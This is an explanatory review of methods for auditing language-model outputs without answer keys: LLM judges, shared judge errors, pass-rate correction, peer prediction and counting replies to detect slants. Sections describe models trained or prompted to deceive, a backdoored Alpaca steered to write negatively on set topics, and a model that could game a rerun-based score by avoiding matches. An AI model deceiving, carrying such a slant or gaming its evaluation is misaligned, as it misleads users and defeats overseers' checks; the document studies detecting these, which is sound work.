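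| Shown with the summary | Bad sentences flagged | Good sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the reference summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. If a sentence correctly reports that a minister resigned on Tuesday but the reference summary leaves out the day, the judge finds no support for "Tuesday" and flags the sentence, even though the article would have confirmed it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference even when it had both, because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this explanation.

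On questions with a single correct answer, the reference answer had the opposite effect. Kumar and colleagues used 500 pairs of correct and invented answers, and gave the judge the reference answer, a passage of background knowledge, or neither.

| Shown with the question and answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.645 |
| Background knowledge | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 |

Adding the reference to the background knowledge raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge is almost certain to pass it, and it wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. The share of invented answers it caught is a fairer comparison. That share was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with only the background knowledge.

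Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. Two further runs reproduced each result, but each result comes from one judge and one collection. The tasks also differed in other ways, as one involved sentences in a summary and the other involved whole answers. The explanation is still convincing because it predicts the kind of error the judge made, which was to flag good sentences that the reference did not cover. The same would probably happen with household advice, where sensible replies also differ.

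An auditor should therefore give the judge the material that the output must be consistent with, such as the article, rather than an example of a good output. It must be the right material. In a separate test on answers drawn from retrieved passages, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no passages, 7.5 with the right ones and 20.9 with passages from an unrelated question. The judge does not need the whole source. Given only the three most relevant sentences for each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Advice about the house has no single source of this kind, but the auditor could supply the couple's circumstances and the relevant law.

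A judge without a reference can also be too harsh. In the summary experiment, Gemini had nothing to compare the sentences against and flagged 80% of the good ones. Much of the difference from the more generous results probably arose because Gemini was told to look for defects, and an error raised in any of three attempts counted. A judge without evidence may thus be too lenient when asked whether a reply is acceptable and too harsh when asked what is wrong with it.

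Acting on such complaints can make a reply worse. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, models revised their replies after reading complaints from a judge that had not seen the user's instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised that share to 87%.

### Records with gaps

The supplied material may also be incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet, which newer standards often replace. The judge had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. It received the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, and sometimes a line from an official-looking record. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as still in force.

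The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations affected by the deletions each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had enough evidence to catch most of these errors but disregarded it when the record contradicted it. After a warning that the record was incomplete, the first three judges caught most of the errors that the record had led them to miss, but some false alarms also returned. Lee and colleagues found a different problem, in which judges gave too little weight to a supplied reference, whereas these judges relied too heavily on a supplied record. An auditor therefore has to test a judge with the kind of material it will get rather than assume either behaviour.

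### Why more judges add little

Using several judges might correct some of the mistakes a single judge makes, but judge models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the average correlation φ between the errors of any two judges. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

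n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings held by a minority of people, because Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed.

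The panel did beat the average judge, which was right on about 67.5% of the pairs. An auditor without labels does not know which judge is best, so a panel offers some protection against picking a poor one. But agreement among the judges is much weaker evidence than an auditor would expect from the number of votes.

Judges of different designs also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Each judge had to decide whether a reply in HealthBench met a criterion. The labels were physicians' majority verdicts. Jev made 92 errors, and in those cases 55.8% of the verdicts from three language-model judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, repeated Jev's error.

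Judges would repeat some errors by chance, especially on criteria that each judge often gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated this chance repetition from how often each judge made the same mistake on other replies with the same criterion and the same correct verdict. They found that independent judges would have repeated only 27.5% of the errors. The gap was wider for 12 errors about which Jev was especially confident. The language models repeated them in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected from independent judges. Physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12, so disagreement among doctors cannot explain the repetition.

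Because the judges make many of the same errors, a majority vote can correct little. On HealthBench, the majority vote of the three language models was 2.2 points less accurate than Gemini alone, although the difference could be due to chance. Across nine collections of human judgments, no majority vote of this kind was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

AICET suggests a different voting rule for overly agreeable judges, in which a minority can veto an output. Suppose three judges each pass 96% of good outputs and catch 25% of bad ones, and any one of them can reject an output. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 58% of bad outputs and reject 12% of good ones. Shared errors would make the gain smaller, because the judges would often miss the same bad outputs.

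### Answers of known quality

An auditor can find out how a judge behaves by slipping in control answers, whose quality is already known. In the German law benchmark, Zubaer and colleagues submitted three for each of the 81 cases:

- The reference solution to the case, which should get full marks.
- The reference solution to a different case, which is expert legal writing that answers the wrong question.
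- A copy of the facts of the case, with no analysis.

The three judges' median score was 100 for every correct solution and 0 for the other two kinds of answer. This rules out some serious faults, such as rewarding any text that is long and full of legal citations. But Zubaer and colleagues point out that these are the easy cases. The judges could see the reference solution, so they needed no legal judgement to notice that an answer belonged to another case. They agreed much less about real essays, giving Claude Opus 5 average marks of 70, 74 and 90.

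*L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, also had its judges mark expert reference answers to 48 tasks. If a judge rejects many of these, it is probably too strict. To check whether a judge is too lenient, the auditor needs controls with realistic faults, like the single errors that Farrow and colleagues planted in medical replies.

Good controls are pairs that differ only in the fault. Shah and colleagues paired each outdated citation with the same citation on an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. A judge that flags any citation of an old document would flag both. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. For the house question, an auditor could submit a good reply with and without the myth that couples gain the rights of marriage after living together for two years.

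The controls need checking too, as the truncated answers in Ballı's experiment showed. They can also be too easy. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short science answers, each from a random selection of ten required points, and often replaced the missing points with misleading sentences on the same topic. An earlier, easier set had produced almost no errors to study. On the harder set, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

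### Correcting the pass rate

Once an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, the overall results can be corrected. Sensitivity is here the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it rejects. The judge passes some good replies and some bad ones, so

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

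Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's replies and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected pass rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.40/0.55, which is about 73%.

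Correcting a judge's pass rate can also raise it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and people then checked them. The judge passed 62.1% of the answers, while the people accepted 72.0%. The judge's specificity was 0.97, but its sensitivity was only 0.85, partly because it rejected answers that were right but not specific enough.

The judge's verdicts alone cannot supply these two rates. Each row of this table produces the same observed result.

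| True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 73% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Any | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |

The judge in the last row passes four replies in five regardless of quality, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Statistics that need no labels do not solve this problem. Zhu calculated a standard measure of internal consistency for Claude Haiku's verdicts and got 0.522, while perfectly correct verdicts on the same answers gave 0.523. The measure mostly reflected the set of answers rather than the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

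The auditor therefore needs a sample of replies that people have already judged good or bad, with enough agreement to treat their verdicts as correct. The sample must contain plenty of bad replies. If the specificity of 0.60 came from a judge rejecting 12 of 20 bad replies, the true specificity could plausibly be between 0.39 and 0.78, and the corrected rate between 56% and 79%. If the judge had rejected 120 of 200, the plausible range for the corrected rate would narrow to between 69% and 76%.

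Small errors matter even more with a poor judge. At a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the formula divides by 0.21, so a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by almost five points.

The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. Control answers may not meet this condition, because a planted error can be easier to spot than a natural one. Drawing the labelled sample at random from the replies under audit is safer.

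### Prediction-powered inference

With a random sample of this kind, the auditor can also use prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes the judge's average over all the replies and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

estimate = average verdict on all replies + average of (label − verdict) on the labelled sample

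Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies, and people label a random 200 of them as good or bad. A pass or a good label counts as 1, and a rejection or a bad label as 0. In the sample, the judge passes 160 replies and people accept 146. The judge wrongly passes 22 and wrongly rejects 8, so the human score minus the judge's score averages (8 − 22)/200, or −7 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 80% gives an estimate that people would accept 73% of all 10,000 replies.

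The approximate standard error is

√( variance of verdicts / N + variance of (label − verdict) / n )

where N is the number of replies the judge has rated and n is the number that people have labelled. In this example the 95% margin of error is 5.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.2 points. Ten thousand verdicts from this judge are thus worth only about 66 more human labels. A judge that disagreed with people on only 6 of the 200 replies, three in each direction, would cut the margin to 2.6 points, as if people had labelled almost 1,200 replies.

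The saving in true labels depends on how good the judge is. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no better than the model it rates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This is common in audits of the most capable models, because no stronger judge is available.

Prediction-powered inference works for scores as well as for pass or fail, and a bad judge widens the margin of error without biasing the estimate. It still needs settled human labels, which are hard to get when qualified people disagree. Like the rate correction, it describes only the whole batch. In the example above, about one in seven of the replies the judge passed is bad, but the auditor does not know which ones.

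## Scoring models by how well their answers predict one another

Correcting a judge's verdicts requires a sample of replies that people have already marked. Peer prediction tries to avoid this requirement by rewarding each answer for the information it carries about other answers on the same subject, so the auditor needs several answers but no answer key. Economists designed the method for people, and researchers have since adapted it to language models.

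### Paying raters without an answer key

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a scoring method to encourage honest reviews when nobody can check whether a reviewer liked a product, as with online recommendations. Suppose two people try the same restaurants, each likes half of them, and they agree on 80%. The method treats one person's report of "good" as a forecast that the other will say "good" with probability 0.8. The first person's score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the other's actual report, so a match scores ln 0.8 (−0.22) and a mismatch scores ln 0.2 (−1.61).

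A rater who liked the food scores −0.50 on average for saying so and −1.33 for saying "bad". Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying if the others are honest. But the system has to know the 80% figure beforehand, and honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both raters say "good" whether or not they liked the food, each gets −0.22 every time, which is more than honest raters average.

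Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, reduced the pull towards consensus by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. Suppose a survey asks whether couples in England gain the rights of marriage by living together for two years, and 65% wrongly say yes. People who believe the myth expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who know the law also know about the myth, so the collective prediction for "no" is only 20%. "No" scores 0.56, which is ln(0.35/0.20), and "yes" scores −0.21, which is ln(0.65/0.80). The right answer scores higher even though most people got it wrong, but this could not happen if everyone believed the myth.

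### Determinant mutual information

A simpler reward would be one point whenever two raters agree. The honest restaurant reviewers would agree 80% of the time, but two reviewers who always said "good" would agree every time. Similarly, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that a language model rewarded for agreeing with the model it checks can earn more by approving a wrong answer than by rejecting it.

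Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, proposed a score that gives nothing for empty agreement. It uses a table of how often each pair of reports occurs over many questions:

| | Rater B says yes | Rater B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rater A says no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The determinant mutual information (DMI) is the absolute value of the table's determinant:

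DMI = | 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 | = 0.15

If rater A always says yes, the top row becomes 0.5 and 0.5, the bottom row becomes 0 and 0, and the score is 0. Distorting only some reports also lowers the score, to 0.12 if A changes a fifth of its "no" reports to "yes". But if A reverses every report, the score stays at 0.15, because a rater who is always reversed is as informative as an honest one. The auditor needs some other way to tell the two apart.

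Kong proved that this method is "dominantly truthful". *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines this to mean that honest reporting maximises a rater's expected payment whatever the others do, and beats uninformative reporting if the others are honest. The proof requires that the raters' opinions follow the same joint distribution on every question and that each rater uses the same reporting rule throughout. It also requires at least twice as many questions as there are possible reports, so yes-or-no reports need at least four questions.

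Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, proved that an unbiased estimate needs at least four pairs of reports. This holds for every measure that is zero for unrelated reports and never rises when a rater distorts its reports, except the measure that is always zero. With four or five pairs of yes-or-no reports, only the squared determinant and its rescaled versions can be estimated without bias. With six pairs, other measures can be too.

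Four questions are enough for an estimate that is right on average, but not for a precise one. Aznag and colleagues multiply the squared determinant by 16 so that its maximum is 1, which gives 0.36 for the table above. Their estimate from four questions can take only three values:

- 8/3 if the raters agree on all four questions, with two "yes" and two "no" each, or disagree on all four with the same balance.
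- −4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once.
- 0 in every other case.

For the raters in the table, about 81% of batches score 0. The standard deviation is about 1.0, nearly three times the average score, so an auditor would need to average about 100 batches to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three language models with about seven billion parameters each. The models judged whether another model's answers were right, and adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds to raise their scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their majority vote was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the majority vote was 22.5% accurate, which was also the best result of the methods tested but below the 25% expected from random guessing.

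### Honest is not the same as correct

Kong's proof is about honesty, meaning that raters report what they believe. A high score indicates accuracy only under a further assumption, called conditional independence. It means that, once the correct answer is fixed, one rater's mistakes carry no information about another's. The score then splits into separate factors for the two raters:

DMI = | J_A | × | J_B | × π(1 − π)

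Here π is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, and J is a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If π is 0.5 and the raters are equally good, a score of 0.15 means each is right about 89% of the time.

Without this assumption, a high score doesn't show that the models' answers are correct. Suppose two models approve answers that sound confident and reject the rest, and confidence has nothing to do with correctness. If half the answers sound confident, the models agree perfectly and get a DMI of 0.25, the highest possible score for yes-or-no reports, even for models that are always right.

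Chen and colleagues argue that their models meet the assumption because they run separately. Running separately stops the models from copying each other during the test, but they may still have learned the same mistakes in training.

### Predicting another model's text

DMI cannot be applied directly to free text, because its table would need a row and a column for every possible reply. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, has no exactly unbiased estimate from a fixed number of questions. Methods for free text therefore use a language model to estimate how much one reply reveals about another.

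Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, do this with token probabilities. The models under evaluation are called participants. In each round, one participant's reply is the source, which receives the score, and another's is the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target:

1. The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show it how the target tends to answer.
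2. It sees the new question and the source's answer. The method records the probability that the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
3. The method repeats this without any of the source's answers.
4. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities:

   score = log P(target | source) − log P(target)

If the expert gives the target's reply a log probability of −310 on its own and −290 after reading the source, the source earns 20 points. Each participant's final score is its average over all targets and experts.

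For the question about helping to pay for a girlfriend's house, a reply that recommends a written agreement makes other replies about agreements and ownership easier to predict. It could earn points even if those replies reach a different conclusion, so the method doesn't penalize every difference in meaning.

### A small expert against a larger judge

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, rewritten so that the models had to answer in free text. Typical answers were 300 to 1,000 words long. The questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

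One experiment tested whether the scores could repair a dishonest model. The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. The training worked less well when a seven-billion-parameter judge chose the preferred answers instead.

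In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. Judge models did worse than random guessing at telling them apart when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and generally worked better as the size gap grew. The researchers suggest that a lie affects a weak expert more because it depends on the source, while a strong expert can work out the answer itself.

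Small experts also did better at predicting whether an answer was correct. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and correctness.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

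With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues say the correlations are low partly because correctness has only two values. But this explains little of why they are so low, because if half the answers were correct and a normally distributed score perfectly separated them from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.80.

Scores seem to track accuracy better when averaged over whole subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy in a subject was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore seems more useful for comparing models over many technical questions than for accepting or rejecting a single piece of advice.

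The choice of expert also matters a great deal, and Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. An auditor who does this still needs a short answer key. The method is also slower than judging. A run over all the questions with two participants took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

### What the guarantees require

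Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The result covers one participant lying while the others stay honest, but not several lying together.

A second theorem allows priors to differ if they come from the same population and differ by a limited amount. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with a possible gain from lying of at most ε, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

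(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ )

I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can predict another's, L₀ limits how far the priors can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Qiu and colleagues consider a question with four options, where everyone gives each option a probability of at least 1%. In the worst case, I₀ and L₀ are then about 4.6 each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters would require roughly 160,000 of each, even if I₀ + L₀ were only 1 and ε were 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer. The theorem doesn't show that it does, but the experiments, which used a handful of each, provide some evidence.

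Giving participants an incentive to be honest also does not show an auditor who is lying. If an expert's probabilities are fully consistent, Bayes' theorem makes the score symmetrical, so reading A's answer raises the log probability of B's answer by exactly as much as reading B's answer raises the log probability of A's. With only two participants, a lie by one therefore lowers both scores equally.

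In practice the scores differ, because real experts' probabilities are not fully consistent. Qiu and colleagues paired honest and deceptive copies of the same model, and the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The best result came from an expert almost five times the size of the participants, so a smaller expert is not always better. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory alone suggests the method would work only on models trained with these scores.

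The method can fail when several models are deceptive. In a group of four with a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

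Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid the need for them by giving a model, called the critic, two texts and asking whether they come from the same source. For summaries, the source is the original article. Half the pairs really do share a source, and the others are shuffled. The score is

true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

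If the critic correctly classifies 90% of the real pairs and 85% of the shuffled pairs, the score is 0.75. This score is a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and shuffled pairs, which is 0 if the two kinds are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation distance because it has a maximum. They proved a limit on how much shared information anyone can reliably certify from N pairs of reports if they use only counts of which reports coincide and have no prior knowledge of the reports' distribution. For Shannon's measure, the limit is ln(2kN²), where 1/k is part of the allowed chance of error. With 1,000 pairs and k = 20, that is about 17.5 nats, and certifying 100 nats could take around 10²¹ pairs. For total variation, the limit with 1,000 pairs is almost 1, the highest possible value. The theorem supports the choice of measure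 but doesn't predict how well the critic will do, because it describes the worst case and a language model that understands the texts has prior knowledge.

For the test, GPT-4o mini wrote translations, summaries, and reviews of scientific papers under about 30 different instructions. Some texts were faithful, while others were lazy or deliberately misleading. The method had to score pairs of faithful texts above pairs in which one text was bad. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77 on translations and summaries, but only 0.54, close to chance, on reviews of scientific papers. It averaged 0.73 over all ten datasets. The same model acting as a judge averaged 0.66, even though it could see the source.

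The method was also more robust than the judge when the researchers made superficial changes to the texts, such as changing capitalization or adding strings of characters. On summaries of Reddit posts, its AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge's was between 0.54 and 0.67.

However, the average scores show that a false text can share plenty of information with a true one.

| Type of text | News summaries | Paper reviews |
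|---|---|---|
| Faithful model text | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Text written by people | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Invented conspiracy theory | 0.62 | – |
| Altered research results | – | 0.89 |
| Minimal effort | 0.39 | 0.89 |

A review that misstated a paper's results scored higher than real human reviews, probably because it still mentioned the paper's topic and methods. A reply to the house question that contains the myth about marriage rights would be just as easy to match with other replies about the same couple. A laptop recommendation from a model that always favours one brand would also be just as easy to match.

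Robertson and Koyejo state that the method measures shared information, not correctness. Their guarantee against manipulation covers a model that distorts its own information, because distortion cannot increase the information its answer shares with other answers. The guarantee does not extend to a model that adds shared but useless detail, such as repeating every fact in the request, and they did not test attacks designed to do this.

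### Replacing the other models with reruns

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, removes the need for other models by running the same one repeatedly. A critic sorts the replies into types, and one version of the method works as follows:

1. Give the model a random request and record its reply.
2. Run the model again on the same request. If the new reply is of a different type, stop and score −1.
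3. If the types match, run the model on new random requests until a reply of the original type appears. The score is the number of these runs minus 1.

Suppose a model gives each of ten equally common requests its own type of reply. The second reply always matches, and the search takes ten runs on average, so the average score is 9. A model that gives every request the same reply always scores 0. Robertson proved that the average score equals Pearson information, a standard measure of how much the type of reply reveals about the request.

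Unlike semantic entropy, this score does not penalise harmless variety. If one of the ten requests is for a good novel and the model names ten different novels equally often, a match is rare but leads to a search of about 100 runs, so the average score for that request is still 9. But the model would also score 9 if all ten novels were terrible, or if it gave a different wrong answer to each of ten factual questions. The score could expose the model that recommends the same laptop whatever the user needs, since a critic that sorted replies by brand would find no information about the user. However, the score would be the same if that brand did suit everyone.

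The proof requires the runs to be independent for a given request, and the model and critic to behave the same way throughout. A model that noticed the search could raise its score by avoiding a match. The critic must also be consistent, so that if it matches reply A with B and B with C, it matches A with C. Judgements of similar meaning often don't meet this condition. The number of runs has no upper limit, though in the example above it averages 12. The results are theoretical, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real advice.

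### When models share mistakes

Comparing models with one another can also rank them. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) puts models in groups of three and has each evaluate the other two to identify the worst. Repeating this reliably recovered the true rankings in tests on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue. The method works under certain conditions, and mistakes that the models share could distort any such ranking.

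An example with DMI shows how serious the threat can be. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Model A is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the others'. Models B and C are each right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine judge models.

| Model | Accuracy | DMI with the other two models | Total |
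|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.06 + 0.06 | 0.12 |
| B | 70% | 0.06 + 0.12 | 0.18 |
| C | 70% | 0.06 + 0.12 | 0.18 |

The best model, A, comes last. Even if A were always right, its total would be 0.20, while B and C would each get 0.22. If B and C did not share mistakes, their DMI with each other would be 0.04 and A would come first.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 with ten options each. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. If the models had chosen at random, the most common answer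 would have drawn only about 23% of them. Errors shared this widely were rare, but comparing those models' answers with one another would have rewarded them.

Qiu and colleagues considered a related objection, that their method might merely reward answers that resemble the majority's. They repeated the test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, so neither side had a majority, and small experts could still detect deception. They got similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

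These tests are good evidence against the majority explanation, but they concern deceptive models, not honest models that share a misconception. Shared misconceptions might partly explain why the scores did so badly on general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that models' prior beliefs differ less in technical subjects, where the scores did better.

An auditor cannot count on models from different developers to make different mistakes, although choosing such models should reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes one model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions.

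## Testing many outputs together

If several laptops are equally good and a model always recommends the same one, none of its answers is bad. An auditor can find the favouritism only by counting recommendations over many replies.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted slants that are hard to see in a single reply. They trained versions of Alpaca, a small model, to write negatively about one topic and normally about everything else, a method they call sentiment steering. They gave each version 200 open-ended requests about its topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the replies.

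| Topic | Negative replies, normal model | Negative replies, steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% |

The quality of replies to general requests hardly changed. On the steered topics, GPT-4 rated the replies one to three points lower out of ten, so a judge model can detect some of the damage. But Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to recognise when they read the replies without looking things up.

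The steered model is only 3.2 times as likely as the normal one to give a negative reply about abortion, so one such reply is weak evidence of tampering if tampering is rare. But in 200 replies, the steered model gives about 64 negative ones and the normal model about 20, a gap that chance would almost never produce. CleanGen removed most of a similar slant from individual replies, but unlike counting replies, it requires the model's token probabilities.

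### How many replies an auditor needs

Smaller slants require more replies. Suppose a trusted model mentions a brand favourably in 20% of its replies, and the auditor wants to notice if a suspect model does so in 25%. The auditor first chooses a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal, and the power, which is the chance of noticing a real difference. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the number of replies needed from each model is

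n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. For rates of 20% and 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 replies from each model.

| Rise in favourable mentions | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | about 80 |
| 20% to 30% | about 290 |
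| 20% to 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% to 21% | about 25,600 |

The formula assumes that the replies are independent and that the auditor counts them correctly. Ten replies to the same question usually resemble each other, so they carry less information than replies to ten different questions. If their correlation is 0.3 and the two models get different questions, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many replies, or about 4,000 from each model. Giving both models the same questions offsets part of this increase.

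A judge model's errors also shrink the measured difference. Suppose it detects 90% of favourable mentions but wrongly flags 10% of the other replies. The auditor would then measure rates of 26% and 30% instead of 20% and 25%, and would need about 1,970 replies from each model to detect the difference.

### Paired prompts

An auditor without a trusted model can compare a model's replies with each other. In a paired-prompt audit, two requests differ in one feature, such as the political party they name, and the auditor compares the tone, depth and refusals in the replies. A difference in a single pair is weak evidence because it could be due to chance.

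The direction of the uneven pairs matters as much as their number. Suppose 40 of 200 pairs are uneven, with 30 favouring one party and 10 the other. If the model had no slant, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 0.2% of the time. A split of 20 to 20 would mean the model is erratic, but not that it leans towards either party.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The requests included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three criteria:

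- **Even-handedness.** Both requests should get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives.** The replies should acknowledge the other side of the argument.
- **Refusals.** The model should not decline to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little. The Claude models ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) telling them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. This may account for some of Claude's lead over GPT-5.

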